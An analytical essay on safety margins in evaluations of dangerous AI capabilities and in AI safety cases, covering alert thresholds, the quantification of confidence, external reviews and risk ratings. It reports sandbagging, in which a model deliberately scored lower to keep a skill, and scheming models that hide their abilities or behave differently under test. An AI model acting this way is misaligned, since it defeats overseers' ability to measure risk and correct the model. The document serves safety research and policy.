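A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In December 2024, the evaluation company Apollo Research gave models arithmetic problems and a document saying that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The experiment shows that models can sandbag, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because Apollo set up the incentive.

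A wider margin offers little protection against sandbagging. A model that can choose its score can get 40 as easily as 60, so lowering the alarm from 60 to 50 would not catch it. Training the model on the task may work better. In December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues described an exercise in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team could not reliably identify them. However, a small amount of training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging, but the higher score is what matters for a safety margin.

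Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its safety argument partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as one limitation of the argument that the models' hidden capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### Capability gained after the test

Even an accurate score can soon be out of date. In a study AISI researchers published in March 2026, the best run on the 32-step attack on a company network completed 22 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32. A developer who had regarded the ten missing steps as a comfortable margin would have been wrong within weeks. AISI then spent five months building the Zero Energy network, and OpenAI's newer models solved it the first time the institute tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot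 longer".

Tests that record only success or failure give no warning of such jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same record on Zero Energy whether it failed at the first step or the last. Counting completed steps gives some idea of how close a model is to succeeding, although the last few steps may be much easier or harder than the first.

### Compute steps, alert scores and expiry dates

Companies first expressed these margins in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Under its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, with tests triggering a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. A model just below the warning threshold could then grow fourfold before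 the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

| Company | Testing schedule in its first policy | Main approach in more recent policies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | Dated risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute | Tests of new models, with preset scores suggesting that a threshold may have been reached |
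| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of further training | Regular tests with alert scores below the threshold |

Training compute is easy to track, but it doesn't capture improvements made after training. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompting and tool use. Most improved results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. One such improvement between tests would use up the spare factor of 1.5 in Anthropic's scheme. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold step but lengthened the interval to six months, to give testers time for better elicitation. It also asked them to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.

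Alert scores have lasted better because they can cover any source of improvement. Google DeepMind sets them so that a model triggers an alert if it might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert score for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model was still below the dangerous level.

A developer could choose an alert score by adding up the possible errors. Suppose the dangerous level is again 80. Better elicitation could add ten points, the limited number of tasks could hide another five, and new tools and training could add two points a month, or 12 over the six months between tests. The total is 27 points, so the alert score should be 53. Adding the errors is cautious, but under-elicitation and later gains both make the measured score too low, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

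The same figures determine when the evaluation result should expire. A model that scores 59 is 21 points below the dangerous level. Subtracting 15 points for elicitation and sampling leaves six, which would last three months. The result should expire sooner if someone releases a much better tool for running the model.

Few companies give individual results an expiry date, but regular reports serve a similar purpose. The AI Office's Code of Practice requires companies to provide regular updates, monitor models after release, and run lighter tests at trigger points. Companies can define these points by time or training compute, so testing at fixed steps remains an option. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. An expiry date that assumes steady monthly gains would not protect against capabilities that appear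 this way.

### Inferring a very small risk

The 20 failed attempts are reasonable evidence that a model will usually fail at a similar attack, but very weak evidence that real attacks will almost never succeed. If attackers make 10,000 independent attempts a year, a developer who wants to show that the chance of even one success that year is below 1% has to show that the success rate per attempt is below about one in a million. The test's upper bound on that rate is 14%, about 140,000 times higher.

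A developer who cannot run millions of tests has to argue that the model is so far below the dangerous level that success is extremely unlikely. To do this, the developer must estimate how quickly risk falls as ability falls. Suppose a score of 80 corresponds to a yearly risk of one in 100, and analysts think that each ten-point drop below 80 cuts the risk tenfold. The next table shows what happens if a tenfold cut actually takes a 15-point drop.

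| Limit per year | Highest acceptable score, as estimated | Highest acceptable score, in reality | Extra margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 65 | 5 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 35 | 15 points |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | 5 | 25 points |

The margin must grow because the analysts are extrapolating further from the one point they know. The 27 points for errors in the test are additional. With a limit of one in 100,000, the alert score would be 8. With a limit of one in 10 million, it would be below zero, so no result on this test could show that the model was safe enough. The developer would need an easier test, on which failure would be more informative, or a different kind of evidence.

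Sandbagging can set a floor on the estimated risk well before that. If there is a 1% chance that a model is hiding its ability and would really score 80, that chance alone adds a yearly risk of one in 10,000, however low the measured score is.

### The cost of false alarms

A lower alert score causes more false alarms, which can delay a release or lead the company to restrict useful work. For example, OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Some of those accounts may belong to people trying to protect their own networks.

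Companies have sometimes accepted this downside. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for dangerous weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability for Astra. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its results on Zero Energy support that rating, so the early alarm seems to have been justified in this case.

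The number of false alarms a developer should accept depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If treating a dangerous model as safe is 100 times as harmful as treating a safe one as dangerous, the developer should treat a model as dangerous whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. People may then start ignoring them, or the developer may be tempted to raise the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some of their safety commitments over time without a clear justification.

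A developer can reduce the burden of a wide margin by responding to an alarm with further testing before imposing restrictions. A score of 53, for example, could lead to longer tests with better tools and more tasks. If the extra work cut the allowance for under-elicitation from ten points to three, and the allowance for too few tasks from five to two, the developer could wait for a score of 63 on the new tests before adding safeguards. A model that still scored 58 would avoid unnecessary restrictions, and one that rose to 70 with better tools would get safeguards in time.

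## Margins in AI safety cases

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities supports releasing a model only if someone can argue that real attackers would fail too. A safety case sets out that argument in writing, along with everything else the decision depends on. Its margin has to cover the chance that part of the argument is wrong, which developers rarely quantify.

### How a safety case is built

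*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits industries that change too quickly for detailed rules.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives that define "safe enough", the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Its sample objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Readers of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

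Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how to build one. The developer first defines the whole system, including the software and people around the models, and then replaces the vague claim that it won't cause a catastrophe with specific ones, such as that nobody will steal the model. Next, the developer justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system, assesses each part separately, and looks for dangerous interactions between parts. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument:

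- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: it could, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: trustworthy AI advisers, at least as credible as human experts, judge it to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models improve, which also changes the kind of margin. An inability argument can rely on the gap between a model's score and a dangerous score. Once that gap is gone, the developer has to show that its safeguards are stronger than the minimum needed.

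Habli and colleagues object that most safety cases for advanced AI cover the model in isolation. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument also covers conflicts between safety and other values, such as privacy, and the wider system that uses the model, such as a hospital or a vehicle. A model that cannot help anyone build a weapon could still recommend the wrong treatment to a doctor. But a broader case contains more claims, any of which could be false.

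### From a claim to its evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of an inability case for cyberattacks, with details invented for illustration. The table follows one branch from the top claim to its evidence.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk |
| Sub-claim | The system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack |
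| Sub-claim | The developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days |
| Sub-claim | The developer will take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false |
| Evidence | A successful test of the emergency procedure |

The test supports the claim above it only if it resembled a real emergency, which is a separate "side-claim" in the case. A *defeater* is a reason why part of a case might be wrong. Here, it is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure, when a shutdown would cost the company money. Even if the test went perfectly, it may show little about what would happen in a real emergency.

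Claims higher up in the argument are also open to doubt. The seven days allow one for detecting the attack, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the system down, with no delay between steps. Seven days is quick enough only if a new kind of attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time. The evidence for this is that no earlier attack had done more, but attacks that use AI could spread faster.

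### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues used *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the one before, then searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and decides whether any remaining doubts are acceptable. It can then assign a probability to each part of the argument and, if the parts are independent, multiply the probabilities. It can also add up the doubts to get an upper limit on the total doubt, however the parts are related.

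The seven-day claim has seven parts: three judgements about evidence and four side-claims. Barrett and colleagues gave the three judgements illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying the probabilities of all seven parts gave about 20% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts instead gave a total of more than 100%, so that method gave the claim no support. For 95% confidence in the claim, each part would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut a system down.

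The next table adds up equal doubts to show how much is allowed for each part.

| Total doubt allowed | Doubt allowed per part, 7 parts | Doubt allowed per part, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 70 million | 1 in a billion |

If nobody can say how large the risk would be when the case is wrong, the last row applies to Buhl and colleagues' sample objective. The doubt about the case must then be smaller than the limit, as in the earlier worst-case formula for a claim and its doubt.

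This arithmetic penalises careful authors, because stating a hidden assumption as a separate claim lowers the calculated confidence even though the argument already depended on it. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

Assuming that errors are independent is cautious when a safety case needs every claim to be true, because shared causes of error reduce the total doubt. Seven claims with a 0.7% doubt each have a total doubt of about 5% if they fail independently, but only 0.7% if they always fail together. The same assumption is dangerous when one argument serves as a backup for another, because a shared cause of error then increases the total doubt, as it does with reactor safeguards.

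### Attempts to measure confidence

Barrett and colleagues got the probabilities for their cyber case from a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on the same small language model, GPT-4o mini. Each expert played a role, such as an economist or a futurist, and could revise its answer over up to five rounds after seeing a summary of the other experts' answers. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did.

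The panel then gave seven of eight defeaters a 62–73% chance of being true, including the concern that developers have a financial reason to avoid shutdowns (67%). It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, which is that models scheme and get around the training meant to reveal their abilities. Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the case would remove or reduce most of these problems.

Ten repetitions of the procedure gave standard deviations of only four to seven percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but not that different assessors would agree, since every panellist was the same model with the same blind spots. The study did not compare human assessors. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, which is a drawback when the decision depends on the difference between 99.3% and 99.99%.

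Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had earlier reviewed methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. According to Barrett and colleagues, the two researchers found that supporters usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system.

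Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 assigns probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a logical check, and that its calculations are cautious. But cautious calculations cannot correct a badly wrong input. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them mainly to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest parts. This is a sensible use, but it does not help a regulator who has to compare a risk with a numerical limit.

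Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical confidence. In a survey of 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 viewed it negatively, five had no clear view and one viewed it positively. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is.

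Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, and want separate risk models to supply the missing estimates. But a numerical target is of little use if nobody explains it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample case with a target of one in 10,000. One defeater still open in that case is that nobody has derived the target or assessed how confident they are of meeting it.

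### A published case under review

These problems arise in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it both understood its own situation and could act as stealthily as the most skilled people. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for flaws in DeepMind's safety case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They challenged the first step of its argument with accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight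 Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike failure is good evidence that a single change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage.

The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They gave no probabilities because the inputs would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, but did not estimate the risk that remained because of them or state its confidence in the conclusion.

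The review judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one. Some of the criticisms concern format and have little bearing on whether Gemini was dangerous. The doubts about the first step matter more, since better test results would not remove them.

### Thirteen to one

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that companies will make a convincing case that much more powerful AI is safe. In one version of this argument, a company building AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work should make the case that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, over the company's lifetime, is below 0.25%. According to this argument, companies have less than a 20% chance of doing so if they build such AI within four years.

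One obstacle is security, because the company would have to stop the most capable governments from stealing its models. Another is *scheming*, in which an AI hides its aims until it has a good opportunity to act on them. By the argument's estimate, the chance of scheming would still be about 3% even if all the evidence from training and tests looked favourable. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence that is about 13 times as likely to turn up if the AI is safe as if it is not. (An exact calculation gives slightly more than 12.) A control argument could provide the same reduction in risk by showing that a scheming AI would rarely succeed in causing a catastrophe. But the argument also includes an estimated 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction through control without becoming uncompetitive.

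The next table starts from the same 3% and varies the limit.

| Limit | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 in 400 (0.25%) | 12 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 310 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 310,000 to 1 |

If a scheming AI has a 1% chance of looking safe on a test, a good result is at most 100-to-1 evidence that the AI is not scheming. A scheming AI would try to look safe, so the actual chance may be much higher. Combining several tests helps only if an AI that recognizes one as a test would not recognize the others.

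The figures are personal judgements, and the calculation assumes that scheming leads to catastrophe unless control prevents it. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 0.1% would need no further evidence to meet the 0.25% limit, but a safety case has to persuade people who do not share its author's starting point, and experts disagree widely about scheming. An 80% chance that an AI is safe is also much less useful than it sounds if nobody can tell whether this particular AI is safe.

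Proponents of this argument do not expect companies to pause until they have a high-assurance case, and think a careful company often shouldn't, because less careful rivals would take the lead. They consider a case for a 5% limit more achievable, and would put more effort into finding clear evidence of danger and comparing safety techniques. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect companies to release models without high-assurance cases, so the wording of the companies' conclusions matters.

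### What "low" means

Anthropic states its conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. The *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) kept "very low" but put the risk higher than for earlier models. The rating rose to "low" in August and was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

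Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later system card, a document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said the new rating reflected its "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. The rating therefore reflects doubt about the argument as well as evidence of harm. Including both is good practice, but readers can't tell how much each contributes.

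Anthropic raised the rating partly because it was uncertain, so better test results alone would not justify returning to "very low". Anthropic would need to explain the incidents well enough to predict when similar behaviour will occur, and confirm any improvement in real use, since models may behave differently when they suspect a test. It would also need arguments that hold even if its models can hide their abilities. Several claims in its August risk report treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety, and strong hidden abilities would weaken all of them at once.

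Anthropic could also say what range of probabilities each word it uses for risk covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, described the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. If the ranges had been defined, readers could have judged whether the difference mattered.

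### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can make a second argument that does not share all the weaknesses of the developer's own. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

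Some outside reviews only check the developer's argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Reviewers who work this way can find gaps in the reasoning but may miss facts the company got wrong or left out.

METR had much more information when it examined the risks from automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to a second argument, because METR drew its own conclusions from internal evidence. However, Anthropic, to avoid helping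 competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

A review reduces doubt more when the reviewers are more likely to notice a flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's argument is seriously flawed. If reviewers with their own evidence would catch 80% of such flaws, their approval lowers the chance to about 1%. If reviewers who share most of the developer's assumptions would catch only 20%, their approval lowers it only to about 4%.

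Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's record is some evidence of independence, since it earlier concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating. But METR depends on companies for access and data. It works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its pilot assessment in early 2026 also included Google and Meta. This lets it compare companies, but a blind spot in its methods could affect its conclusions about all of them.

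OpenAI's four assessors could bring more variety. Goodfire, for example, studies the internal workings of models, which could reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. However, each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If other people can repeat a test, they do not have to trust the evaluator who first ran it.

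### Widening the margin without numbers

A developer can widen the margin by making the conclusion depend less on any one claim. In the sample case with the one-in-10,000 target, many defeaters that would invalidate an inability argument on its own matter less because the case also relies heavily on control. A regulator could adapt the nuclear rule that no single failure may disable a reactor's protection, and require that the conclusion still hold if any one claim is false. A case that combined an inability argument with a control argument would not meet this requirement if both assumed that the model cannot hide its abilities.

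The search for defeaters should be thorough, and people who want the case to succeed should not run it alone. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review found that its safety case had become a paper exercise. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" for why a system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. These experts will also be biased, and someone can raise a doubt about any system. The developer should therefore record why it dismissed each defeater, as *Defeater Cards* recommends, so that others can check its reasons. A list of unresolved defeaters is also hard to interpret unless readers know how much effort went into the search, because a short list may only mean that nobody looked for long.

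Limits on deployment reduce the harm if the safety case is wrong. A developer can release a model to fewer users, deny it access to critical systems, or require a person to approve irreversible actions. These limits help only if they cover the routes to catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2. Keeping the model internal prevented misuse by the public, but it did not rule out sabotage of the company's own research, where the model was already in use. Cutting a model's tasks by 99% would likewise achieve little if most of the danger came from the remaining 1%.

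The developer should also state in advance what would reopen the case. Buhl and colleagues' example case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the argument. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report set conditions for applying its conclusion to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

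Such conditions should cover safety cases that rely on other safety cases. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its assessment partly on the "very low" rating of Fable 5, which it described as at least as capable overall as Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for the model underlying Fable 5 to "low". A rule that reopened every case built on a changed rating would have required Anthropic to reassess Opus 5 as well.
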